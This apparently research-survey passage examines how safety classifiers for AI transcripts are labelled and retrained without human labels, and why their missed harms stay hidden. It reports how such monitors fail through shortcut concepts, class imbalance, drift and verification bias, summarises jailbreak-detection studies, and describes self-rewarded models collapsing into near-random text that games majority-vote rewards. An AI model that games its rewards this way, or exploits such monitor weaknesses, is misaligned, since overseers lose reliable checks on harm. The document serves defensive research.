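4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The labels "false, true, false, true" contain no contradiction, and each one helps to predict the others. If the model gave each hidden label a probability of 0.9, the score would be 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. The labels "true, false, false, true" also contain no contradiction, but they don't fit a single idea of harmlessness, and with probabilities of 0.5 they would score about −139. Swapping true and false in the first set gives "true, false, true, false", which fits together almost as well. It scores lower only because the model learned in pretraining what "harmless" usually means.

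Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step.

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the best score.
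4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. Because the program can revisit labels, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

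The developer then fine-tunes the pretrained model on the final labels. For datasets too large to fit in a prompt, Wen and colleagues split the data into parts and relabel each part with a model trained on the rest. The Qwen team did much the same with the two halves of its data.

### How good the labels are

The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama models on labels from different sources.

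| Source of labels | Maths solutions | Common misconceptions | Better of two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's true labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | Not given |
| Crowdworkers | Not given | Not given | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

The last column is the closest to safety work, since people judged which response was more helpful and harmless. The result on misconceptions is probably too high, because the consistency rule for that dataset used the true labels. Answers with the same true label had to get the same predicted label, so one obvious answer could determine the labels of several difficult ones.

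Wen and colleagues also trained reward models with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons. These models beat reward models trained on 512 high-quality human labels by an average of 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM had about ten times as many examples, but that is a realistic advantage when human labels are scarce. With 5,000 human labels, the human-supervised model was slightly worse than ICM's with Haiku but better with Sonnet.

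An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with an ICM reward model performed as well, on average, as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, so it may have missed errors that it shared with them.

Moral judgment is another close comparison to safety classification. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used ICM to label everyday moral claims with four open models. The labels were at least 81% accurate with each model, but accuracy varied by concept. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant.

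Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that these successes are possible because pretraining provides the supervision, by making most consistent but false sets of labels less probable than true ones. Whether this is enough to single out the truth remains an open question. Their theory also predicts that accuracy can fall badly when the unlabelled examples come from an area that the training data barely covered, such as, potentially, a new kind of severe harm.

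Low base rates create a further problem for ICM. On the response comparisons, the search almost always gave every example the same label unless the consistency rule prevented it. No such rule applies to separate transcripts, since they could all be safe without contradiction. Suppose that one transcript in 100 is harmful. With correct labels, the model might give the harmful one a probability of 0.7 for "harmful" and each of the others 0.99 for "safe", for a total log probability of −1.35. If the harmful transcript is labelled "safe" too, all the examples have the same label, and the model might give each of the other 99 a probability of 0.999. Even if it still gives the mislabelled transcript only 0.3 for "safe", the total is −1.30, so the wrong set of labels scores higher.

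### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

A much simpler method, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, gets similar results on the same benchmarks. The model labels some examples without help, and the developer puts a sample of these in the prompt when the model labels the next batch. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, repeated this twice. With a consistency rule added, the method closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Even random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, so much of the benefit comes from showing the model what the task looks like.

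True labels regained their advantage with about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000. Fine-tuning on them gained about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the response comparisons, its labels rose to about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without true labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

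The prompts contained equal numbers of "true" and "false" examples, which suits balanced benchmarks. In the running example, a prompt with 64 transcripts the classifier labeled "harmful" and 64 it labeled "safe" would contain about 26 safe transcripts marked "harmful". Only about one prompt in four would contain a correctly labeled severe case.

### When another concept is more salient

A concept is salient if it is prominent in how the model represents the text. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

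An earlier method shows why consistency alone can't identify the right concept. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) adds "yes" and then "no" to each question and reads the model's internal activations. It trains a probe, a small linear classifier, to give the two versions confident and opposite scores, p₊ and p₋:

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question can minimize this loss. For example, a probe could set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 whenever a film review mentions a dog, and do the reverse otherwise. Both terms of the loss would be zero, whether or not the review was positive. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart, and accuracy at identifying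 positive reviews fell to 50%.

Those words were artificial, and the poem prompt never named the right concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran more realistic tests with prompts that did name it. They used pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and several kinds of method:

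- prompting, including bootstrapped few-shot prompting as a cheaper substitute for ICM
- probes trained without labels, including CCS and one based on the direction in which the activations vary most
- an easy-to-hard probe, trained on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger
- combinations of these, including ensembles of many probes

In one test, the prompt asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, explicitness. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, and most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

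The effect depended on the competing feature. In maths problems, a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

### When nearly all the training commands are safe

The second challenge was class imbalance. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands written by AI agents, and the malicious sequences downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set.

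Canavan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every cut-off. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sequence gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

When 99% or 100% of the training commands were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Even 0.87 may be too low for a safety classifier. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off with a 0.5% false alarm rate would catch about 16% of the malicious sequences at an AUROC of 0.87 and about 5% at 0.75.

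Imbalance can hurt the unsupervised probes because of how researchers prepare the activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the probe doesn't just learn which word they added. Suppose the activations contain a signal of +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. When half the commands are safe, the average signal is zero, so subtracting it leaves the signal unchanged. When 99% are safe, nearly all the "no" answers to "Is this suspicious?" are true, so subtracting their average removes most of the signal. The signal's variance falls to 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 4% of its value in balanced data, and it falls to zero when every command is safe.

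However, on maths data, CCS and the probe based on the largest variation did about as well as they did with balanced data, or better, when every solution in the training set was wrong. They did much worse when every solution was correct. The argument above predicts worse results in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that performance on the commands was low even on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length. Another possible shortcut was that a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but none of the malicious ones.

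### Confident answers to unanswerable questions

In the third challenge, the data mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores. Instead, all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the maths, or more so. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. A safety classifier with this fault could confidently label transcripts on which experts disagree, and those labels would pass a confidence cut-off.

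Ensembles helped in some tests. On the political statements, ensembles built from the main directions of variation were the only methods whose labels matched factual correctness more closely than political leaning. The same approach didn't solve the problem with explicit comments, and no method did well on all three challenges.

Canavan and colleagues note that they didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and that some of their data, such as the mixture of maths and politics, were unrealistic. They also didn't run ICM itself. They mainly warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods where they have no true labels to check against.

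### Settling on a related concept

A safety classifier could go wrong in the same way by learning to recognize hostile language instead of harm. Suppose that in the running example, all 700 overt cases are hostile, none of the disguised or severe cases are, and 300 harmless transcripts are also hostile. Labels based on hostility would be wrong for 600 of the 100,000 transcripts, an accuracy of 99.4%. This is slightly better than the original classifier's 99.24%, but the labels would miss all 50 severe cases. They would also predict one another well, because hostility is a coherent concept.

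Further training on the model's own judgments probably wouldn't change the concept. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. Its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the other 22 the model just became more confident.

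A quick human check would not reliably reveal the problem either. If people reviewed 100 randomly chosen labels from the hostility classifier, there would be a 55% chance that all 100 were correct.

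## What happens over many rounds of retraining

Developers retrain a deployed safety classifier many times as new conversations arrive. In a single round of self-training, the teacher's labels stay fixed, and a result such as Wei and colleagues' theorem can bound the student's error relative to the teacher's. Over many rounds, each student becomes the next teacher, so the theorem covers the second round only if the new teacher also meets its conditions. If an isolated group of severe cases lost its few correct labels in the first round, the second student has no correct labels from that group to learn from.

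Small losses also compound over rounds of retraining. Suppose each new classifier catches 98% of the harmful cases its predecessor caught, and no others. A developer who compares each version with the previous one would hardly notice the loss, but after 52 weekly rounds the classifier would catch only about 35% as many cases as the first one did. This kind of cumulative change is called drift.

### How far a bias can grow

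Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when drift stays within limits. They had in mind a program that tags photographs. Some people post photographs with the program's tags, and its developer later collects them as training data. In their setup, the developer starts with only human-labelled examples. In each round, the developer adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, then trains a new model on everything collected so far.

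The analysis follows one chosen statistic, such as the share of examples labelled "harmful". The calibration error δ is the most by which this statistic can differ, on average, between a model's labels and the labels it was trained on. (This is a different sense of calibration from the one used for scores.) If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, then in every round

drift from the true value ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

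The multiplier comes from mixing the model's labels with human labels, which have no drift. Suppose the training data have drifted by B. A model trained on them produces labels that are off by up to B + δ, but these labels make up only k/(m + k) of the new data. The drift stops growing when B = k/(m + k) × (B + δ), which gives B = kδ/m. Training a model on these data adds one more δ, for a total of (m + k)/m × δ.

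If people label 1,000 of every 100,000 new transcripts and the classifier labels the other 99,000, the multiplier is 100. If people label 10,000, it is 10. The classifier in the running example labels 1.23% of transcripts "harmful" when the true share is 1%, so δ is at least 0.23 percentage points. If δ is exactly 0.23 points, the share could drift by up to 23 points in the first case and 2.3 points in the second, though the real drift may be much smaller.

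For severe harm, the limit is too loose to help. Severe cases are 0.05% of all transcripts, and the classifier labels only a tenth of them "harmful", so δ for this statistic is 0.045 percentage points. Even with the multiplier of 10, the limit is 0.45 points, nine times the share of transcripts that are severe. To guarantee that at least half of the severe cases kept the label "harmful", the developer would need a classifier that starts with 95% recall on them, or 99.5% with the multiplier of 100.

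A limit on one statistic doesn't constrain others. The overall share of "harmful" labels could stay at exactly 1% even if false alarms replaced every severe case. The theory also assumes that the mix of inputs never changes, which is reasonable for holiday photographs but doubtful for attacks on an AI system.

### Picking the likeliest label

The size of δ depends partly on how the model turns its probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women who work in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. "Nurse" is the most accurate guess for each photograph, so a model that picks the most likely label calls all the women nurses. The next training set then contains too many photographs labeled "nurse". A model that draws labels at random according to its probabilities would label two-thirds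 of the photographs "nurse" and keep the original proportions.

The same choice arises when a classifier can't tell apart 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which are harmful. Picking the likeliest label marks all of them "safe". Drawing labels at random, with a 10% chance of "harmful", marks about 100 as harmful, but only about 10 of those are. This roughly preserves the overall share of harmful transcripts, but most of the "harmful" labels are wrong. Random labels might be usable for training, but a developer wouldn't want to block users based on them.

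Chance can also remove every "harmful" label from a small group of cases. If a classifier gives all 50 severe cases a 0.02 probability of being harmful, one round of labels sampled from those scores has a 36% chance of marking none of them "harmful".

Models that pick the most likely label can still preserve the proportions of labels in their training data if they fit those labels almost perfectly. If a few photographs in a group labeled mostly "nurse" are labeled "doctor", the network memorizes those labels too, and it labels similar new photographs "doctor" about as often. Researchers have observed this in image classifiers, but the general claim is still a conjecture and applies only to groups that the network can recognize.

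### Three feedback experiments

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks, adding 5,000 examples per round. In the first, half of the images showed dogs and the rest were spread over nine other classes. They started with 50,000 labelled images and ran 90 rounds. The share of images the model classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold.

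The second task was to describe what people in photographs are doing and who they are. The researchers looked at activities for which about 70% of the labels were "female". The first model labeled 90% of these photographs "female", an error of 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model and 95% when half did. The upper limits on the error, five times and twice the initial 20 points, were useless here because both would put the share above 100%. Activities with mostly male labels drifted just as quickly in the other direction.

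In the third task, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences, some of them toxic, and supplied 80% of the new text in each round. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the more likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most likely sentence. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text.

| After 13 rounds | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
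|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5%, unchanged | Down from 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | Up from 0.4 to 0.6 | Up from 2.5 to 5.7 |

With beam search, the number of quotation marks grew by more than the theoretical limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model only, which can give too low a value. When they trained each model for five times as long, so that it overfitted its training data, beam search ended with 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7. This supports the idea that memorization preserves proportions, but the overfitted model was also far worse at predicting new text. The drop in toxicity is more worrying for safety work, because a rare class can shrink in the same way. Toxic sentences made up 23% of the original data, the first model produced fewer, and the loop with beam search moved further from that share.

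### Collapse

With no new human labels, *m* is zero and the formula gives no limit. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) studied this case in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. Their classifiers update themselves on each batch of unlabelled data they classify, to adjust to new conditions such as a change of light. The researchers call a classifier collapsed when it has stopped predicting some class that still occurs.

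They analysed a simple model with two classes, negative and positive, whose examples are numbers that follow two bell curves. The classifier stores an average and a spread for each class and gives each new example to the class that fits it better. It then updates the average for that class:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × average of the examples just given that label

Every positive example labelled "negative" pulls the negative average towards the positive class. Let *D* be the distance between the true averages of the two classes, *d* the distance from the stored negative average to the true positive one, and ε the share of true positives among the examples labelled "negative". The negative average keeps moving towards the positive class while

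ε > 1 − d/D

At the start *d* equals *D*, so any ε above zero satisfies the condition. As the average moves, *d* shrinks and the condition gets harder to meet. With D = 2 and ε steady at 10%, the average would stop after moving 0.2. Collapse therefore requires ε to keep rising, which happens when each shift of the average causes more mistakes. In the end state, every example is labeled "negative", so ε equals the base rate.

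Hoang and colleagues use "false negative rate" for ε, the share of predicted negatives that are actually positive. The term normally means the share of positives that a classifier misses, and the two rates can differ greatly when positives are rare. In the running example, the classifier misses 26.5% of harmful transcripts, but only 0.27% of the transcripts it labels "safe" are harmful. If it collapsed completely and labelled every transcript "safe", it would miss 100% of harmful transcripts, but ε would rise only to 1%. The average transcript labelled "safe" would also hardly change, because it would be only 1% of the way from the average truly safe transcript to the average harmful one.

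In a simulation with equally common classes, the researchers flipped 10% of the correct "positive" labels at every step, and the classifier collapsed as predicted. When they flipped no labels, it stayed accurate, so self-updating alone did not cause the collapse.

### Twenty passes through the same photographs

Hoang and colleagues then tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs damaged in various ways, such as by blur or noise. Each classifier went through the same sequence of damaged photographs 20 times, and most of the photographs in each batch came from a few classes. The table gives the error rates.

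| Method | 1st pass | 5th pass | 10th pass | 20th pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| RoTTA, an earlier method | 24.6% | 38.2% | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| Reset after every 1,000 images | 31.1% | 31.9% | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| PeTTA, the researchers' method | 24.3% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 23.0% |

A one-pass test would have ranked RoTTA far above a classifier that never updates, but by the seventh pass RoTTA was worse. It eventually labeled nearly all animals "deer" and vehicles "airplane". Classes that the original network treated as similar were the most likely to merge. For a safety classifier, disguised harm and ordinary conversation would be such a pair.

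PeTTA measures how far the network's internal representation of each class has moved from the original, on a scale γ from 0 to 1. It then sets

pull towards the original weights = γ × λ₀  and  update rate = (1 − γ) × α₀

where λ₀ and α₀ are starting values. The further the network has moved, the harder it is to move it again. A further penalty, the anchor loss, keeps its predictions close to those of the original network. On the damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the average error over 20 passes was 42.6% without these measures, 25.4% with the anchor loss alone and 22.8% with everything. Su, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, reached a similar conclusion. Self-training alone did badly when new images differed strongly from the training images, and worked much better when they also kept each class close to its original statistics.

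Hoang and colleagues don't claim that PeTTA rules out collapse. PeTTA also preserves the original classifier's mistakes, because its anchor loss pulls scores back to their old values, as a stored soft label does.

Another approach is to end each round by training on the human labels. Karisani (2024), in *Neural Networks Against (And For) Self-Training*, starts every round with a fresh network and trains it first on the pseudo-labels, beginning with the newest, which are probably the noisiest. The human labels come last because networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. One test was to find tweets that report side effects of medicines, a rare class. With 500 human labels, F1 was 0.312 without self-training, 0.335 with ordinary self-training and 0.421 with the new method. Mixing the two kinds of labels and giving pseudo-labels half weight gave an F1 of 0.365. Ordinary self-training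 got worse if it used all 10,000 unlabelled tweets, so Karisani used held-out labels to decide when to stop it, while the new method used all the tweets. But the new method, too, can correct only mistakes that the human labels cover.

### Language models that judge their own answers

Language models trained on their own judgments can improve at first and then collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded agreement with the most common answer, as in the majority-vote method described earlier. At best, this roughly doubled accuracy on new problems, and on two of three training sets it matched training with true answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write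 near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns full reward because all 32 responses agree.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three self-reward methods collapsed on two sets of maths problems, and one model gave "0" as its final answer even when its reasoning was correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model failed under long training except one specialized in maths, which stayed stable when rewarded for majority answers but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding majority answers drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

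Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping training early worked well when they used true answers for 1% of the problems to find the peak. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they measured difficulty by how often the model's answers agreed. They also took all the labels from the original model instead of the current one, and training stayed stable with about the same accuracy. This replaces repeated relabeling with a single round, so the labels contain the original mistakes but don't get worse.

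Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, help explain why self-training works at all when many labels are wrong. Each training step adds up the effects of many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. Wrong labels that push in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. The researchers tested this by flipping correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that favoured short answers over long ones. They measured how closely the direction of the expected training step matched that of the step from true answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means a step away from it.

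| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are measurement error. Mistakes in majority votes behaved like random flips, with a match of 0.997, but small differences added up over many steps. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the model's own labels and to 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that training steps were much less useful with labels from the original model, even though those labels were nearly as accurate as current ones. This finding is in tension with the earlier experiments, in which fixed labels succeeded.

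These findings apply only partly to safety classifiers, because a classifier's mistakes on severe harm all push towards "safe" rather than being scattered. Wilson and colleagues show that random flips at a rate *e* shrink the expected training step to 1 − 2*e* times its true size. The same factor applies to a classifier trained with cross-entropy when its score is 0.5. The factor is 0.8 for overt harm, where 10% of the labels are wrong, and −0.8 for severe harm, where 90% are wrong. The negative factor means that the expected step goes in the wrong direction, and averaging over more transcripts only makes this more reliable.

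Collapse would also be harder to notice in a safety classifier than in a maths model. A maths model that always answers "0" has an accuracy near zero, but a classifier that always answers "safe" is still right in almost every case. A developer who wanted to stop training early would therefore have to track recall on harmful cases. Small datasets are safer in the maths experiments, as He and colleagues also found, but a deployed classifier keeps receiving new conversations.

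### When the harms change

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on safety classifiers. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around an AI system's safety training. The researchers assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on human labels from the start of this period and then retrained it on its own labels. The table shows recall at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.1% in the first row and 0.3% in the others.

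| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With a month of human labels, self-training worked as well as having people label every prompt, even though Taori and Hashimoto's formula sets no limit on how far errors can grow without new human labels. Self-training succeeded because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new prompts were similar enough to earlier ones for the classifier to label them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next week's prompts.

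The effect of weekly self-training depended on the setup. With only a week of human labels and a false alarm rate of 1%, it lowered recall from 98.0% to 97.5%. Recall also fell, from 96.4% to 95.6%, when the researchers trained only the last part of the network. Retraining on just the half of the prompts that the classifier was least sure about gave a recall of 97.8%, compared with 99.8% when retraining on all the prompts.

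The test was also easier than real use in some ways. About 17% of the prompts were jailbreaks, and the researchers made 3,000 of these by combining only 76 templates with different harmful requests. They assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the classifier.

Malware is a harder test because its makers change it to escape detection. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, retrained malware detectors every month on pseudo-labels. In two collections, this self-training reduced the share of malware missed, but by less than retraining on true labels did. In one collection of Android apps, about 4% of the test apps were malicious. A detector that was never retrained missed 65.6% of the malicious apps, one retrained with their self-training method missed 56.6%, and one retrained on true labels missed 41.2%. In the second collection, the figures for another kind of detector were 49.9%, 29.4%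 and 14.4%.

Alam and colleagues also found that the detectors were less confident on malware than on harmless apps, because malware changes more. A single confidence cut-off would therefore reject the newest malware first, so they gave each class its own cut-off, which moves with the average confidence of that month's predictions. An earlier system, DroidEvolver, had looked successful, but its performance suddenly dropped when other researchers tested it with a realistic share of malware.

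None of this helps much if a new kind of harm appears suddenly. Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained classifier on two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from its training data. Among the jailbreaks that drew harmful responses, it caught 14% of one type and 10% of the other. Suppose that 100 attacks of the first type arrive each week and recall stays at 14%. After ten weeks, the training data contain 860 of these attacks marked "safe" and 140 marked "harmful". If people then label 100 more correctly, only 22% of the attacks are marked "harmful", and a classifier that can't tell them apart would score them all at about 0.22. The developer would also have to remove or correct the old pseudo-labels.

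Piet and colleagues built a second detector to find such attacks sooner, one that doesn't learn from the classifier's labels. When a prompt draws a harmful response, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The detector then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the responses. It caught 79% of one new type of attack and 51% of the other, with a false alarm rate of 1% on ordinary prompts. It can't find an attack until one has succeeded, and it relies on another classifier to recognize the harmful response.

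## Why the missed cases do not show up in the test scores

Measuring a classifier's recall requires knowing which harmful cases it missed, and ordinary tests often don't count them. The test labels may come from a model that misses the same cases, or people may check only what the classifier flagged. Even with correct labels, a single average over several kinds of harm can hide a failure on the rarest kind.

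### Test labels from the teacher

Suppose the developer in the running example tests the next classifier against the first one's labels. A student that copied the first classifier exactly would score 100% on both recall and precision, although its true recall would be 73.5%. A better student that also flagged the 45 severe cases the first classifier missed would score lower, because the test would count all 45 as false alarms and measured precision would fall to 96.5%.

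Few developers would test a classifier on its own labels, but some use the same teacher to label both the training data and the test data. Avinash and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review their labels, including those in the test set. They left Gemini out of their comparison of guardrails because it had been the teacher, but they included their own models, which had trained on Gemini's labels and explanations. That training probably helped their models' scores. On toxic text, their models' F1 for the harmful class was 0.83, while Llama Guard 4 scored 0.38. Part of that gap may come from Gemini and Meta using different thresholds for toxicity. GPT-4.1 also scored 0.83 without training on Gemini's labels, so the labels can't be entirely peculiar to Gemini, though capable models tend to share errors.

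### Checking only what the classifier flags

Human labels solve this problem only if people label the right transcripts. Reviewers usually see what the classifier flagged. In the running example they would read 1,230 transcripts and find 735 harmful ones. Nobody has read the unflagged transcripts, so there are no known misses, and

apparent recall = 735 / (735 + 0) = 100%

A classifier that caught only 10 of the 1,000 harmful transcripts would also have an apparent recall of 100%. The measured precision, about 60%, is correct. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about medical tests, where the predictive values (precision is one of them) are unbiased if the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result.

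Medical researchers call the error in recall "verification bias". It arises because doctors mostly order a biopsy or other definitive test for patients whose first test looked abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had the disease |
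|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But if 5 in 40 patients with normal scans have the disease, there should be about 50 cases among all 400. Scaling up the abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 cases. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. This correction goes back to Begg and Greenes, who published it in 1983:

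corrected recall = F × f / (F × f + U × u)

*F* and *U* are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and *f* and *u* are the shares of each that people find to be positive when they check a sample. If nobody checks unflagged cases, *u* is unknown, and leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

The bias is common even where researchers have known about it for decades. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

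A developer might instead treat an unflagged transcript as safe unless someone complains. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar shortcut in a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test, and the researchers counted the other 74 as free of clots because no signs of one appeared later. A weaker check on the negatives makes a test look better than it is. If complaints revealed 10 of the 265 missed transcripts, the developer would measure a recall of 735 out of 745, or 98.7%.

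### Selective labels

The same difficulty appears wherever a decision determines which outcomes are observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) names it and uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company could easily check a model that was stricter than its loan officers, because its records showed whether borrowers had repaid. But the records could not show whether applicants rejected by the officers would have repaid if the model had accepted them.

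Selective labels make the version already running look better than a new one. Suppose a new version misses 10 overt cases that the old one caught, but catches 40 severe cases that the old one missed. Its true recall is 76.5%, up from 73.5%. But on the transcripts that people have already checked, the old version has a recall of 100% and the new one 98.6%. The developer can fix the comparison with little effort by having people label the transcripts that only the new version flags. This shows which version catches more harm, but not how much harm both miss.

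Selecting which cases get labels can even reverse a test result. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from a heart tracing (ECG) whether a patient would soon need a stent or bypass surgery. The training labels existed only for patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. The models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among these patients. For patients who had no such test, the researchers used serious heart problems and deaths in the next 30 days as a rough sign of missed disease. The models' AUROC on this measure was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

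The study's explanation is that a patient with a normal ECG gets the invasive test only if something else, such as the symptoms, worries the doctor. So among tested patients, a normal ECG often goes with disease, and the models learn to treat it as a warning sign. The two groups had different outcome measures, which could account for some of the drop, but the reversal also appeared in a simulation that used one outcome throughout. A safety classifier could learn similar false clues if many of its "harmful" labels came from user reports or police inquiries, since these depend on things that aren't in the transcript.

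Retraining on selective labels can make a model's errors worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. There are two kinds of case, and all of them are positive. The model has a single weight, and increasing it raises the scores of one kind and lowers the scores of the other. The model gets labels only for the kind it scores highly, which makes up 10% of the cases. The best model would give both kinds a score of 0.5 if every label were available. Training on only the labels the model collects pushes the weight as high as it can go, and the model becomes as certain as it can be that the other 90% are negative.

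Statisticians often deal with skewed samples by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of case. Xie, Sun and Li (2023) point out in *Semi-supervised Learning with Support Isolation by Small-Paced Self-Training* that this requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label. A hard filter gives the rejected cases no chance, so people have to read some of the transcripts that the classifier did not flag.

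### What a random audit can find

The running example has 98,770 unflagged transcripts. Of these, 265 are harmful, including 45 that are severe. If people read 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random, they will find 2.7 harmful ones on average. Each one they find adds about 99 to the estimated number of misses in the whole pool, so the estimate of recall depends heavily on which transcripts happen to be drawn.

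| Harmful transcripts found | Probability | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 100% |
| 1 | 18% | 88% |
| 2 | 25% | 79% |
| 3 | 22% | 71% |
| 4 | 15% | 65% |
| 5 or more | 13% | 60% or less |

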